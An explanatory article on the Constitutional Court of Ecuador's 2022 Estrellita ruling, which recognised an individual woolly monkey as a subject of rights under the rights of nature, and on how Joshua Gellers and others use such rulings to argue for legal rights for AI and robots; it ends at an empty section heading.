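# Ecuador's Estrellita monkey ruling and the argument for legal rights for non-humans, including AI

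## What happened to Estrellita, and what did the court decide about her?

Estrellita was a woolly monkey who spent 18 years in a private house in Ambato, a city in the Ecuadorian Andes. She died in a zoo in October 2019, four weeks after officials seized her. On 27 January 2022, in Case No. 253-20-JH, the Constitutional Court of Ecuador held that the rights the constitution grants to nature also protect individual animals, and that Estrellita's treatment had violated those rights. Her keeper did not get what she had asked for, but the ruling binds other Ecuadorian courts. In the wider debate over which non-humans can hold legal rights, the political scientist Joshua Gellers and others use rulings of this kind to argue that such rights could extend to AI systems.

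### The law behind the case

Article 10 of Ecuador's 2008 constitution lists people, communities, peoples and nationalities as holders of constitutional rights, and says nature holds the rights the constitution recognises for it. Articles 71 to 74 set out those rights. Under Article 71, nature, or Pacha Mama, has a right to full respect, both for its existence and for the way it sustains and renews its life cycles, its structure, its workings and the processes by which it evolves. Any person, community, people or nationality may demand that the public authorities honour these rights, so claimants can sue on nature's behalf without having suffered any harm themselves. The article also requires the state to promote respect for all the elements that form an ecosystem.

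Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation due to people harmed by the damage. Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could lead to the extinction of species, the destruction of ecosystems or the permanent alteration of natural cycles. Article 74 gives people and communities a right to benefit from the environment and from natural resources that allow them to live well. None of the four articles names animals as holders of rights. Escobar Haro and Defaz Andrango (2026), in *Análisis de la legislación ecuatoriana sobre los derechos de los animales*, point out that environmental and animal-protection movements pressed their case while the constitution was being drafted, but the drafters did not extend the rights of nature to animals specifically.

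A subject of rights is any being or entity, human or not, that can hold legal rights. According to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), a subject of rights can also seek protection and repair of those rights before officials and courts (paragraph 160). A human has to do this on nature's behalf. English-language debate is more often about legal personhood, the status a company has when the law treats it as a person. The two ideas overlap, but under Ecuador's constitution a subject of rights does not have to be a legal person. Paragraph 55 of the judgment lists the constitution's subjects of rights: individuals, legal entities, indigenous peoples, the Afro-Ecuadorian people and nature. The constitution includes nature without requiring anyone to declare it a person first, and the judges likewise recognized animals as subjects of rights without declaring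 them persons. Burbano's lawyers used the term "non-human person", but the court's summary of its holdings uses only "subjects of rights".

Habeas corpus is a court action that challenges an unlawful detention. Article 89 of Ecuador's constitution makes it available to anyone unlawfully detained by an authority or a private person. The action also protects detainees' lives and physical integrity.

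The case reached the Constitutional Court through a selection process rather than an ordinary appeal. Final rulings in habeas corpus actions go to the court, where a chamber of three judges selects some that the full court can use to set precedent that binds everyone. The chamber selected this one on 22 December 2020, by two votes to one, because the court had never ruled on whether an animal could be a subject of rights. Judge Teresa Nuques Martínez was assigned the case by lot and drafted the judgment. The court considered the written file complete enough to decide the case on the merits (paragraph 23).

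### The seizure, the death and the petition

Ana Beatriz Burbano Proaño, a librarian, kept Estrellita from the time the monkey was one month old. She described herself as Estrellita's mother and caregiver, and told the courts that Estrellita had become part of the family and communicated with its members through gestures and sounds.

In September 2018 an anonymous complaint brought police and environment officials to the house. They got no cooperation at the door, but they could see a monkey on the outside terrace, and the ministry's report recommended keeping watch until staff could photograph it. That took almost a year. On 11 September 2019, the day after an inspection finally produced usable pictures, officials entered with a search warrant and a police special-operations group. Burbano repeatedly refused to give the monkey up. By the police account, officers then physically restrained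 her without injuring her, and ministry staff took Estrellita to the San Martín Eco Zoo in the nearby canton of Baños. (The English translation of the judgment dates the seizure to 2009 at one point, a misprint.)

Nixón Manuel Núñez, a veterinarian, found the monkey underweight and malnourished, with damaged fur and teeth so worn that she struggled with solid food. On 3 October he reported that she was recovering well, but she died on the morning of 9 October. His necropsy attributed her death to cardiorespiratory arrest, brought on by lung, kidney and liver problems that he thought had built up over years. He also wrote that she had spent 23 days in quarantine, a figure the court repeats in paragraph 151. She died 28 days after the seizure, so the figure fits only if counted from 16 September, when the ministry issued its written order placing her in custody.

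The ministry continued its case against Burbano after Estrellita died. On 14 January 2020, three months after the death, it fined Burbano $3,940 for keeping wildlife without a permit and ordered the monkey's confiscation. The zoo had the body in a freezer for possible taxidermy.

On 6 December 2019, eight weeks after Estrellita's death, Burbano filed for habeas corpus against the ministry, the zoo's owner and the State Attorney General's Office. She asked for Estrellita's immediate return and a licence to keep her, arguing that a monkey raised among people could neither join a troop of her own kind nor live decently in a cage. The judge in Baños closed the case when neither Burbano nor her lawyers appeared at the first hearing. The court had originally announced an impossible date for the hearing, and the correction reached Burbano nine minutes after it was due to start. The provincial court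 annulled the proceedings and ordered a new hearing.

At that hearing, on 21 February 2020, Burbano's lawyers said they had learned of the death only that day. They accused the ministry of procedural fraud for keeping silent about it during the earlier proceedings. They now asked for a new necropsy, Estrellita's body, and a declaration that her right to life had been violated. Five days later the judge refused the petition. He found the seizure lawful and noted that the monkey had died before the petition was filed.

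The provincial court upheld the refusal on 10 June 2020, reasoning in part that the rights of nature belong to humanity as a whole. It cited a Colombian ruling that had denied habeas corpus to a spectacled bear named Chucho. The court found it inconceivable that Burbano had not known of the death, since anyone can visit the zoo. It also criticized the ministry, which had known of the death but had not told the court promptly, and asked the Judiciary Council to investigate both sides (paragraph 49).

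### The court's three questions

The Constitutional Court of Ecuador first accepted that the rights of nature can protect a single animal. It then considered in turn whether Estrellita's removal from the wild, her seizure and her custody in the zoo had violated those rights.

The court had little information about Estrellita's removal from the forest. The facts in the judgment begin with her arrival at the house and don't include who took her. The judges looked instead at the effects of the removal. Her species is endangered in Ecuador and breeds slowly, so losing one young female also means losing her potential offspring. In the house she had lacked adequate food and a suitable environment. Nobody had tried to return her to the wild in 18 years, including Burbano, the authorities and people who could have seen her on the terrace, although Article 71 would have let any of them act (paragraph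 129).

From this the court concluded, in paragraph 134, that the episode "could be considered a violation" of her rights to integrity and to life. It meant the right to life in what it called its positive dimension, the state's duty to run a system that protects life and punishes attacks on it. Then it drew back. In paragraph 137 it said that it could not declare any violation for this period, because the purpose of the habeas corpus action limited its review. What it did instead was set minimum conditions for anyone who keeps a wild animal, in public or private hands:

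- suitable food and water;
- surroundings fit for the species, with shelter, rest and freedom of movement;
- sanitary conditions that protect health;
- enough space and contact to allow natural behaviour;
- a life free of violence, disproportionate cruelty, fear and distress.

The finding on the seizure is much firmer. The court accepted that officials may confiscate wildlife and punish people who keep it illegally. It objected that they had obtained a warrant to enter Burbano's home but had not assessed Estrellita's condition, considered a transition period for an animal so attached to humans, or asked whether a zoo was the right place for her. Officials issued the written order for the seizure five days after it took place (paragraph 144). The court agreed with a brief from Harvard Law School's animal law programme and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, that she had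 needed specialised care. In paragraph 145 it held that the failure to consider her circumstances violated her right to physical and psychological integrity, and with it the rights of nature, though it conceded that nothing showed the seizure had been decisive in her death.

In future cases, any restriction on a wild animal's movement must have a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and proportionate. Officials must examine the individual animal first, including how strongly it has bonded with its keeper, and must record whether that keeper might qualify for a licence. If they catch someone committing a wildlife offence, they may separate the animal at once and do the assessment afterwards.

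The third question, about the zoo, depended on how Estrellita died. Burbano blamed the zoo's owner. The ministry's report pointed to years of poor diet and confinement under Burbano's care. It relied on a necropsy by Núñez, who had also assessed the monkey's health in custody, and Burbano's lawyers had asked for a second necropsy. In paragraph 153 the court called the cause of death a disputed fact without sufficient evidence. Yet in the next paragraph it said that the death was not natural, and that Estrellita's physical state resulted from acts or omissions by both Burbano and the state bodies involved. In paragraph 155 it declared violations of her rights to life and integrity, and answered yes to all its questions about the case.

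All of them would include the question about her removal from the wild, on which the court had said in paragraph 137 that it could not declare a violation. The court does not explain how the two passages fit together. One possible reading relies on the formal decision, which bases the breach of nature's rights chiefly on the chain of events behind Estrellita's death. The years in the house would then count as part of what led to her death, but not as a separate violation. This reading is charitable, and it makes the finding on the right to life depend on a cause of death that the court itself considered unproven. The finding on the seizure avoids this problem because it is based on an identified act, authority and right, and does not depend on what killed her.

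### Habeas corpus refused

The court revoked both lower rulings and found a violation of rights, but the habeas corpus petition still failed. The judges held it inadmissible because, by the second hearing, Burbano was asking for Estrellita's corpse (paragraph 177). They added that the remains of such animals must go to people with the relevant technical knowledge, which Burbano did not have.

Her original request would also have faced difficulty. She wanted Estrellita moved from the zoo back to the house, but the court described a return there as "another form of deprivation" of the monkey's freedom (paragraph 172). The judges did not think the house was suitable, though they said someone should have considered whether the zoo was any better.

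The decision does not rule out habeas corpus for a living animal. According to paragraph 164, no rule limits the rights of nature to one type of legal action or bars them from another. If judges find that someone is holding a wild animal unlawfully, they must choose the option that best preserves its life, freedom and integrity. That could be release, a sanctuary, a rehabilitation centre or even a zoo, and the claimant's wishes do not determine the choice (paragraph 173). The lower courts should have referred the evident violations to the Ombudsman's Office, the public body that defends rights in Ecuador, even while refusing the petition.

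The certified vote was seven to two, with Carmen Corral Ponce and Enrique Herrería Bonnet dissenting. Escobar Haro and Defaz Andrango incorrectly date the ruling to 2021 instead of 2022. Burbano had filed a separate constitutional challenge to the lower rulings in July 2020, which remained pending for more than two years after the main case ended. In *Sentencia 810-20-EP/24* (2024), the same court unanimously rejected it because the 2022 judgment had already revoked the rulings she was challenging.

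### The orders and what became of them

With Estrellita dead, the court ordered no compensation and treated the judgment as a form of reparation in itself. Paragraphs 182 and 183 contain four orders for the future:

- The Ministry of Environment was to write a protocol for the seizure of wild animals within 60 days, with the support of the Ombudsman's Office.
- The ministry was also to set minimum conditions for keepers and caretakers of animals within 60 days.
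- The Ombudsman's Office was to draft an animal rights bill within six months.
- The National Assembly was to debate and pass an animal rights law within two years of receiving the bill.

The ministry took three years to issue its two documents. The minister signed an agreement containing both on 28 January 2025, and they came into force on 18 June 2025, when Ecuador's official gazette published them (Registro Oficial, *Quinto Suplemento Nº 62*). The first, a protocol, restates the rights of wild animals from the judgment, with paragraph numbers, and includes the preliminary evaluation that Estrellita never had. The second sets standards for zoos, rescue centres and other authorised keepers of wildlife.

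The Ombudsman's Office presented its bill on 19 August 2022, according to the *Ecuador National Law* page of the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of legal initiatives on the rights of nature. That was about three weeks after its six-month deadline, counting from the date of the judgment, and it gave the Assembly until August 2024.

The bill covered wildlife, pets, farm animals, working animals and the animals that live alongside people in cities. *One step forward, two steps back* (Lostal, 2024) describes it as the first anywhere to seek statutory recognition of rights for all animals. The Ecuadorian news site Primicias reported that the draft would ban pesticides and rat poison, penalise the display of roast chickens and set working hours for working animals. It also reported that industry saw the bill as a threat to the country's food supply.

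On 15 July 2024, with a month left, the Assembly's biodiversity committee approved a version for first debate. This version dropped most of the contentious points, according to Primicias' *Biodiversidad aprueba un 'edulcorado' informe de la polémica ley de defensa*. Members of several parties still criticised the bill in the full Assembly, and it went back to committee.

The committee's text for second debate was a different kind of law with a new name, the Organic Law on Animal Protection. Escobar Haro and Defaz Andrango compared the two texts and found that the Ombudsman's version treats animals as subjects of rights, while the committee's regulates their welfare as an administrative matter. The committee's version also omits the provisions on working animals and the express rights of wild animals, and gives local governments much of the responsibility. In February 2025, hundreds of people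 marched to demand that the Assembly shelve it.

The Assembly missed its deadline, and the proposal was still a bill when Escobar Haro and Defaz Andrango's article went to press in February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the Assembly acted on it later that year. The constitutional basis has been more stable. The ministry's 2025 agreement quotes Articles 10, 71 and 73 as law in force, and the 2026 article still treats Article 71 as the foundation of animal protection in Ecuador.

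## Why does a provision about nature protect a single animal?

Article 71 protects nature and does not mention animals. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador applied it to a monkey, Estrellita, by treating her as a part of nature that shares in its rights. The judges also discussed which animals can feel pain, but Estrellita's protection under the article did not depend on whether she could.

### From nature to one animal

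The argument takes up some seventy paragraphs of the judgment. Reduced to its steps, with paragraph numbers in brackets, it runs as follows:

1. Nature has intrinsic value. It is an end in itself, and people may use it as a means only if they respect that (57).
2. Nature shares its status as a subject of rights with its elements (66). These include water, air, land and light as well as plants and animals (64).
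3. The law protects nature at every level of ecological organisation (70). Note 68 lists six: the individual organism, the population, the community of species, the ecosystem, the biome and the biosphere.
4. The individual organism is the basic unit of that scheme. An animal is such a unit, so it has a value of its own and comes under the rights of nature (73).
5. It would be inconsistent to recognise intrinsic value in nature as a whole and neglect it in the elements (125).
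6. The constitution's list of nature's rights is open, so nature can hold further rights that its protection requires (95 and 96). This leaves room for rights that Articles 71 to 74 do not mention, such as an animal's right to physical integrity.

The court had taken the second step before, when it recognised mangroves, the Los Cedros forest and the Aquepi and Monjas rivers as holders of rights. In the mangrove case, it described nature as a network of living and non-living elements in which damage to one alters the whole system. In Los Cedros, it added that the constitution protects an element even if no court has named it, though naming it helps fit the protection to its needs (67).

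Those cases were about ecosystems. Bernet Kempers points out in *Estrellita and the possibility of nature-based animal rights* that Ecuadorian judges had also protected animal species, including sharks, but for their role in an ecosystem. Nobody had settled whether a single animal was protected regardless of its species' role.

The fifth step is the weakest, because a whole can have value that its parts lack. A forest, for example, can stay healthy while individual trees in it die. The court also argues that protecting only species leaves many individual animals exposed and makes extinction more likely (126). That is a good reason to protect individuals for the sake of their species, but it does not show that an individual matters for its own sake, which the court claims in paragraph 79. The judges were also inconsistent about scope. Their example in paragraph 66 is a wild animal from a threatened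 species, but their summary in paragraph 181 covers animals without qualification.

### "Two? Ten? 100?"

Harvard Law School's animal law programme and the Nonhuman Rights Project had submitted an amicus brief, a submission from outside the case. They asked the court to find that animals can be subjects of rights, that the rights of nature protect them, and that habeas corpus can be appropriate for them. The court adopted the first two points and accepted the third in principle.

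The brief's textual argument relies on the state's duty under Article 71 to promote respect for "all the elements" of an ecosystem. This helps, but a duty to promote respect for something is not the same as a right held by that thing.

The practical argument is better known. If a single animal were not part of nature, hunters who took animals one at a time would never breach Articles 71 to 74, and judges would have to decide how many animals it takes for the rights to apply: "Two? Ten? 100?" The court reproduced the passage in note 119. The brief also pointed out that fewer than ten jaguars remain in Ecuador's Chongón-Colonche mountains, so killing one removes more than a tenth of them.

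A court could also avoid the counting problem by asking whether an act harms a population instead of how many animals it involves. That test would cover the jaguar but might not cover one monkey from a large, stable population. A rule that protects every individual is simpler to apply, but that alone does not make it the correct reading of the constitution.

The brief influenced Teresa Nuques, the judge who drafted the ruling. She told two of the people who wrote the brief that it "shook" her and that she had given animals very little thought before, according to the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *Estrellita Amicus Life-Changing for Ecuadoran Judge* (2025).

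### The part played by sentience

The court introduces sentience at paragraph 84 of the judgment, after placing animals under the rights of nature. The judges present it as another way to classify subjects of rights, and they distinguish two senses of the word.

Sentience in the broad sense is the capacity to perceive stimuli and respond to them. Plants have it, since they grow towards or away from light and water (85). Sentience in the strict sense means processing stimuli into a subjective response, such as pain or pleasure. The court says an individual "must necessarily possess a central nervous system" to do this (86). Humans and many other animals are sentient in the strict sense, but some animal species are not, and the court says one must examine each species to find out which are (87).

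Article 71 protects an animal because it is part of nature. The court also recognises rights in rivers, forests and animals without a central nervous system, none of which would have rights if strict sentience were the condition. This matters for any attempt to extend the ruling to machines. Some passages emphasise sentience without making it a requirement. In paragraph 79 the court quotes Colombia's constitutional court on protecting animals "as sentient beings, individually considered", and in paragraph 89 it singles out humans and some sentient animals as subjects of rights.

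The court says little about what role sentience plays once the article protects an animal. It found a violation of Estrellita's psychological integrity, and it requires keepers to spare animals fear and distress. Both seem to presuppose that the animal can feel, but the judges do not connect them to sentience. Bernet Kempers proposes that sentience helps determine the content of an animal's rights. For example, officials who need to control an invasive species that can feel pain should prefer preventing reproduction to killing. She cites the United Kingdom, where people already use such methods on grey squirrels.

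### Two rules for reading animal rights

The court needed a way to work out what rights a particular animal has. It adopted two principles.

Under the interspecies principle, an animal's rights depend on the characteristics, life cycle and needs of its species (98). The court gives the example of an Andean condor and a pink Amazonian dolphin, which both have a right to food. The condor scavenges and the dolphin mainly eats fish, so the right requires different things for each. Some rights make sense only for certain species, such as the right of migratory animals to the conservation of their migration routes (99).

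The principle of ecological interpretation requires judges and officials to respect the interactions between living things, including competition, parasitism and predation. A predator does not violate its prey's right to life by killing it (102). Officials must also consider each animal as a member of a population, a community and an ecosystem (104). The environmental authority may therefore control animal populations and eliminate invasive species that endanger an ecosystem (105).

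Paragraphs 111 to 115 apply this approach to wild animals, which the court defines as undomesticated animals living in an ecosystem where humans did not put them. Their main right is that human activity should not drive their species to extinction. Wild species and their individual members also have a right not to be hunted, captured, kept or traded.

The most distinctive right is to the free development of animal behaviour, which includes instinct, innate behaviour and whatever an animal learns from others in its population. The state must actively protect this freedom, and no one, including the state, may obstruct it. People may not take wild animals from their habitat and accustom them to human clothing, food or hygiene. Estrellita was kept in much this way. Montes Franceschini and Stilt (2025) report in *Naturalized Rights of Animals, Animalized Rights of Nature* that she drank from cups,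 sat on chairs and wore clothes and diapers.

### What people may still do to animals

The court says animals are not the equals of humans (83). It points to the human capacity for rational reflection and the different protection each species needs.

The court then uses ecological interpretation to allow people to eat animals. It reasons that humans are omnivores and predators and that food is a constitutional right, so their right to feed on other animals "cannot be forbidden" (103). It considers animal husbandry, fishing and hunting for food legitimate (106 to 108). It also accepts domestication for pest control, transport, work, clothing and leisure (109), and links these activities to people's right to benefit from natural resources under Article 74.

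The court adds two qualifications. Article 74 covers an activity only "depending on the particularities of each case" (110), and a judge who hears a habeas corpus petition must check that the animal's treatment is not abusive or disproportionate (175). The court doesn't explain how to apply either qualification, or how to separate legitimate hunting from the hunting that paragraph 112 forbids. Montes Franceschini and Stilt raise the uncertainty about hunting in relation to communities that depend on it for food.

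### The dissents

Carmen Corral Ponce thought the real wrong was Burbano's 18 years of illegal possession of Estrellita. She objected to calling the case "Estrellita Monkey" because the name was a product of that captivity. Her main disagreement was over habeas corpus. Article 89 protects "persons deprived of freedom", and under the Civil Code a natural person is a human being. In her view, sentience cannot make an animal a person.

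She also objected that the law expects a judge to resolve a habeas corpus petition within 48 hours by examining whether a detention is legal, while a wild animal's case would require studies of its health, its attachment to humans and its chances in the wild. She warned of what she considered absurd petitions for cattle in a slaughterhouse or a canary in a cage.

The majority replies that nothing bars the use of habeas corpus for the rights of nature, and that judges should avoid readings that leave those rights unenforceable (162). Its exceptions for farming and domestication also partly answer the worry about cattle. But the majority does not discuss the word "persons" in Article 89. Refusing habeas corpus to animals would not necessarily leave them without a remedy, because Ecuador has another constitutional action, the action for protection, which the court had already used for forests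 and rivers.

Corral Ponce also accused the majority of contradicting itself. The majority held the habeas corpus petition inadmissible, yet revoked the rulings that had refused it, declared a violation and ordered reparations. She wrote that reparations belong only in admissible actions. One answer is that the court had selected the case to set a precedent and wanted to correct the lower judges, who had not addressed evident violations (178). That does not fully explain how an inadmissible petition could lead the court to declare a violation.

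She closes by challenging the sixth step of the majority's reasoning. Article 10 gives nature "those rights recognized by the Constitution", and she reads the rights in Article 71 as belonging to natural environments and habeas corpus as protecting human dignity. The majority relies instead on an open list of rights, which gives fuller protection but follows the wording of Article 10 less closely than her reading does.

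The English edition of the judgment records Enrique Herrería Bonnet's dissenting vote but contains no opinion by him.

### The debate among animal and environmental lawyers

Most animal rights theory in Europe and North America bases rights on an individual animal's capacity to suffer, or on some other morally important capacity. Environmental law usually focuses on species and ecosystems. The two approaches conflict over invasive species, where saving an ecosystem can mean killing healthy animals.

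Bernet Kempers reads the ruling as a way to combine animal rights with the rights of nature, which she calls nature-based animal rights. On this view, rights pass down from nature to species and then to individuals. A judge deciding a case about a squirrel would consider the squirrel itself, whether its species is endangered and the health of its habitat. People would have greater duties to animals closer to them, so they would have to treat a sick animal in their care but not a sick monkey in the forest. Much of this is her own construction, loosely based on the judgment.

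Serra-Palao (2025), in *Naturaleza, animales, derechos*, thinks the court moved too fast. He argues that including animal rights in the rights of nature through the two principles creates inconsistencies between an ethics of wholes and an ethics of individuals. For example, each invasive animal has inherent value under paragraph 73, yet the authorities may eliminate it under paragraph 105.

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that rights can conflict without contradicting each other. Courts routinely balance human rights against one another, and they could require officials to protect an ecosystem by the least harmful method. But this reply implies that an animal's right to life under the ruling is much weaker than a human's, since nobody would accept killing people to restore an ecological balance.

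Condoy Truyenque (2023), in *An Analysis of the Estrellita Constitutional Case from an Animal Rights Perspective*, objects to that weakness. She considers the rights of nature the wrong framework for animals, mainly because ecological interpretation undermines the full realisation of their rights, though she grants that the framework has symbolic and practical value. Bernet Kempers acknowledges the danger of treating whatever is natural as good, and compares the court's defence of meat-eating to the claim that men may rule women because they are physically stronger.

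She replies that human judges would also interpret rights based on sentience, and could be just as lenient to humans. That is true, but it shows only that both approaches carry the risk. Her stronger reply is that the ruling allows anyone to go to court in an animal's name, which animal welfare laws generally do not. Such petitions can still fail. Montes Franceschini and Stilt describe a later case in which officials confiscated a sloth called Cuqui Brown and her keeper of four years petitioned for her return. Two courts rejected the petition, citing Estrellita's case. Given how the Constitutional Court viewed Burbano's similar request, that may have been the right result for the sloth.

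Peters, in *Rights of Nature Include Rights of Domesticated Animals* (2023), criticises the "undue legal privileging of wild animals over domesticated animals". She believes that the ability to suffer is a better basis for rights than being part of nature, and that domesticated animals need legal rights more than mountains do. In the court's defence, the case concerned a wild monkey, and the constitution protects nature but does not make suffering a basis for rights. The court's general holdings also cover all animals. In a passage that Bernet Kempers quotes, Peters herself reads the judgment as implicitly recognising rights for pigs, cows and poultry.

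Other Ecuadorian judges have applied the rights of nature to domesticated animals. In 2019 one held that these rights protect roosters used in cockfights. In June 2022 another relied on Estrellita's case to recognise dogs and cats seized in a money-laundering investigation as subjects of rights. Peters' criticism still applies to the content of the rights, because the Constitutional Court gave a detailed list only for wild animals. Bernet Kempers concedes that ecological interpretation may be of little use for domesticated animals, since their role in an ecosystem beyond serving people is hard to identify.

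Montes Franceschini and Stilt, who helped write the amicus brief, want the animal rights and rights of nature movements to join forces against industrial farming. They argue that industrial farming violates the interspecies principle, because breeders have changed animals so much that many cannot behave as their species normally would. Some chickens grow so fast that their legs can barely support them. They also reject the court's reasoning about meat. They say that being able to digest something does not create a right to eat it, and that the human right to food is a right to adequate nutrition, which plants can provide. They suspect the judges included the passage to avoid antagonising the farming industry.

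The court's qualifications about particular cases and disproportionate treatment give this argument some support, and a future claimant could use them against the worst farming practices. But the court also lists animal husbandry among legitimate human activities and never discusses industrial farms, which makes it hard to accept Montes Franceschini and Stilt's stronger claim that the ruling is "a direct rebuke" to industrial breeding and slaughter.

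## How do Joshua Gellers and others use such rulings to argue for AI rights?

Joshua Gellers is a professor of political science at the University of North Florida whose earlier work was on environmental rights in constitutions. He made his main argument about AI in *Rights for Robots* (Gellers, 2021), before the court ruled on Estrellita. In it, he asks under what conditions some robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights. By "robot" he means a machine that runs on some form of AI, and he uses the word more or less interchangeably with "AI" and "intelligent machine". Other scholars had briefly compared robots with animals or rivers, but Gellers examined the court cases to see what had persuaded judges.

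### Properties and relations

According to Gellers, most writers on the moral status of machines base it either on a property, such as consciousness, or on how people and machines relate to each other.

He finds no single property sufficient on its own. Scholars disagree about what consciousness is, and nobody can check directly whether another being has it. Sentience has a clearer meaning, but he cites the animal rights lawyer Steven Wise, who thinks common-law judges will accept autonomy, but not sentience, as enough for legal personhood. Dignity looks least promising because the usual accounts limit it to humans.

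Gellers concludes that relations are a stronger basis for rights than properties, though they have problems too. Courts have long treated companies and ships as legal persons because it is useful, a ground he calls "societal need". But judges tend to act only after harm has occurred, and critics can accuse them of overriding elected legislators. Another ground is kinship, since some Indigenous and traditional cultures count natural beings, and sometimes objects, among their relatives. Gellers likes this approach because it does not measure everything against humans, but he asks how a judge would know which culture's standard to apply. He also concludes that properties still matter, because people respond to a machine partly according to the properties it seems to have.

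### What he takes from earlier cases

Gellers draws his animal cases from the United States, India, Argentina and Colombia. In New York, the Nonhuman Rights Project sought habeas corpus for Tommy, a chimpanzee kept in a cage on a used trailer lot, citing chimpanzees' autonomy and self-awareness. The judges refused because a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties. Gellers infers that American courts are unlikely to treat a machine as a person unless it can carry out duties and answer for its actions. He suggests that people could get around this by forming an association on a robot's behalf, or that the law could treat robots as minors with human guardians.

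In the Indian case *Karnail Singh*, by contrast, the High Court declared the entire animal kingdom to be legal entities and made Haryana's citizens their guardians. The case involved truck drivers and conductors convicted of taking 29 cows out of the state. The court drew on evidence of animals' abilities, existing non-human legal persons, Eastern religions, the Indian constitution and the need to respond to ecological destruction. Gellers draws from the ruling a method in which judges weigh several kinds of reasons together, though he admits the decision could be an anomaly.

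The nature cases help Gellers more. Judges recognised rivers and other natural entities as legal subjects "without the requisite agonizing" over their properties. In a case about Himalayan glaciers, the court based nature's rights on people's moral duties to future generations, which Gellers takes as evidence that a rights-holder need not be able to owe duties. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records his argument that biocentrism, which values living things, can support rights for nature, but that only ecocentrism, which values the whole system including its non-living parts, might also support rights for machines.

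Gellers is cautious about how far the cases reach. He calls their reasoning "reactive, eclectic, and context-specific", and he leaves open whether judges would do the same for machines, where the need is less urgent. One of his examples is also shaky. He relies on a Colombian judge's grant of habeas corpus to a bear named Chucho, but another Colombian ruling denied it.

### The framework and the ethic

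Gellers then sets out a framework for deciding which kinds of personhood a non-human entity might qualify for. He treats personhood as a step toward rights.

| Kind of personhood | What to consider |
|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality: consciousness, sentience and intentionality (having mental states about things in the world) |
| Moral | Autonomy: intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will |
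| Relational | Contextuality: the entity's place in its social and ecological surroundings. Physicality: its material and how it appears to others |
| Legal | Capacity: the ability to hold rights and burdens. Utility: the practical reasons for granting the status |

Each factor can be strong or weak, and its importance varies with the setting. An entity's relationships also affect whether it qualifies for moral or legal personhood. Gellers says there are no minimum conditions or thresholds, but he also says a robot may become a legal person if it has "sufficient capacity and/or utility". He does not say how much is sufficient, but the wording implies that a machine with no inner life could qualify if the practical benefits were large enough.

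Gellers also proposes a "critical environmental ethic" alongside the framework. It rejects any deep division between nature and human society, and so between natural and made things, which allows him to apply an argument about rivers to robots. The ethic removes humans from the centre of moral concern but gives them a special duty to protect the whole environment, because only they can do it. It covers everything vulnerable within a shared ecology, including combinations of people, animals and machines, and takes inequality and Indigenous thought into account. Under this ethic, an action is right when it tends to promote inclusion, compassion and resilience for all. Those aims also shape which rights a qualifying machine should receive.

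### A robot dog called Fi-Do

Gellers applies all this to two invented cases, a humanoid sex robot and a robot dog. In the second, an elderly woman who lives alone and has lost much of her sight buys the dog and names it Fi-Do. She talks to it all day, and it barks back or settles next to her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar steals its charging station, and Fi-Do runs out of power. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and, if so, whether the burglar violated them.

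The robot is not sentient, so a test of sentience would rule it out. Gellers instead begins with the owner's relationship to it. She has named the robot and feels close to it, which counts towards relational personhood. She hears better than she sees, so its yelp when it bumps into a wall may give her a stronger impression of sentience than of intention. Gellers then considers the wider setting, where her society might attach spiritual value to dogs and technology, and the robot depends on others to keep it charged. All of this informs the assessment of moral personhood.

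He considers capacity and utility when deciding on legal personhood. Making Fi-Do a legal person for the purpose of filing a claim would be more justified if it deterred burglars from robbing elderly people of their companions, or if it led people to treat both robotic and live animals more humanely. Legislators or judges would then spell out the rights.

Gellers says the robot, Fi-Do, could qualify for a limited legal purpose if recognition would bring benefits of this kind, but he never says whether it has rights. He fairly describes the framework and ethic as "menus, not quadratic equations", but two judges could use the same menu and reach opposite results. The benefits he lists also go mostly to people and live animals, and he doesn't explain why a heavier penalty for the burglar would not achieve them.

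### Gellers on Estrellita

The ruling suits Gellers's argument well. His book covers animals and nature in separate chapters, whereas the Constitutional Court of Ecuador protected an animal as part of nature, without requiring sentience.

Yet only one direct use of the ruling by Gellers has come to light, and it is second-hand. *Subject-of-a-Text*, a 2022 post on the Inframethodology blog hosted by Copenhagen Business School, is dedicated to Estrellita. The blogger, most likely the writing consultant Thomas Basbøll, says that "Josh" pointed him to her case. "Josh" is Gellers, since the post introduces Josh Gellers by his full name as a supporter of robot rights. It also says that "Josh" discusses the philosopher Tom Regan in the third chapter of his book, which is the animal rights chapter of *Rights for Robots*.

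Gellers and the blogger had been arguing on Twitter, along with David Gunkel, who also advocates taking robot rights seriously. Gellers and Gunkel challenged the blogger to apply his principle for excluding robots to the animals and rivers that already had rights. Gellers brought up Estrellita as the blogger was finishing a first draft. The post does not include what he said about the ruling, but in context it served as new proof that a rights-holder need not be human.

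Inframethodology accepts that much and calls the ruling "a very correct judgment", though the blogger admits he had not yet looked at it closely. He denies that it supports rights for robots. In his view, animals have rights because they are what Regan called subjects-of-a-life, with desires, memories, emotions and a welfare of their own. The court cites Regan in a footnote. The blogger considers whether GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could have an author's right to be identified. He thinks this right depends on the author's experience, and that GPT-3 has no experience to express.

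The blogger writes that Estrellita had a right to remain with her adoptive mother and that she died of stress, but the court did not recognize such a right or find that stress killed her. More importantly, the court did not base her protection on Regan's theory, so the blogger's reply counts against an argument from animal minds but does not address the argument from the rights of nature. He left rivers and mountains for a second post.

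Elsewhere, Gellers argues from non-human rights in general. His conference paper *Nature and the Law* (Gellers, 2025) discusses Article 71 and the Los Cedros forest case but not Estrellita. He accepts that an entity can have rights without first having personhood, which would let a court skip a step in his earlier framework. He counts 260 approved initiatives worldwide that give nature rights directly and 47 that make it a legal person. The paper makes no case for AI rights and mentions AI mainly as a tool, for example to decode animal communication. He also warns against exporting one people's understanding of nature to places with different traditions. That warning should apply to Ecuador's rulings too, since the country's constitution calls nature Pacha Mama.

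Gellers takes a similar position in his public talks. TEDxJacksonville's *Josh Gellers, PhD* summarises a talk in which he argues that the circle of rights is widening to include non-humans, "both biological and artificial". In *The moral status of non-humans with Josh Gellers* (Byford and Gellers, 2023), a podcast, he discussed rights for nature and robots and the conditions for legal personhood. Neither the talk's summary nor the podcast's topic list mentions Estrellita, though he may have raised her case in the talk or the podcast. An essay on OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, makes a similar argument and refers to "judges adopting holistic interpretations of nature that include animals". The essay names no case, though this description closely fits the Estrellita ruling.

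### Other writers on AI rights

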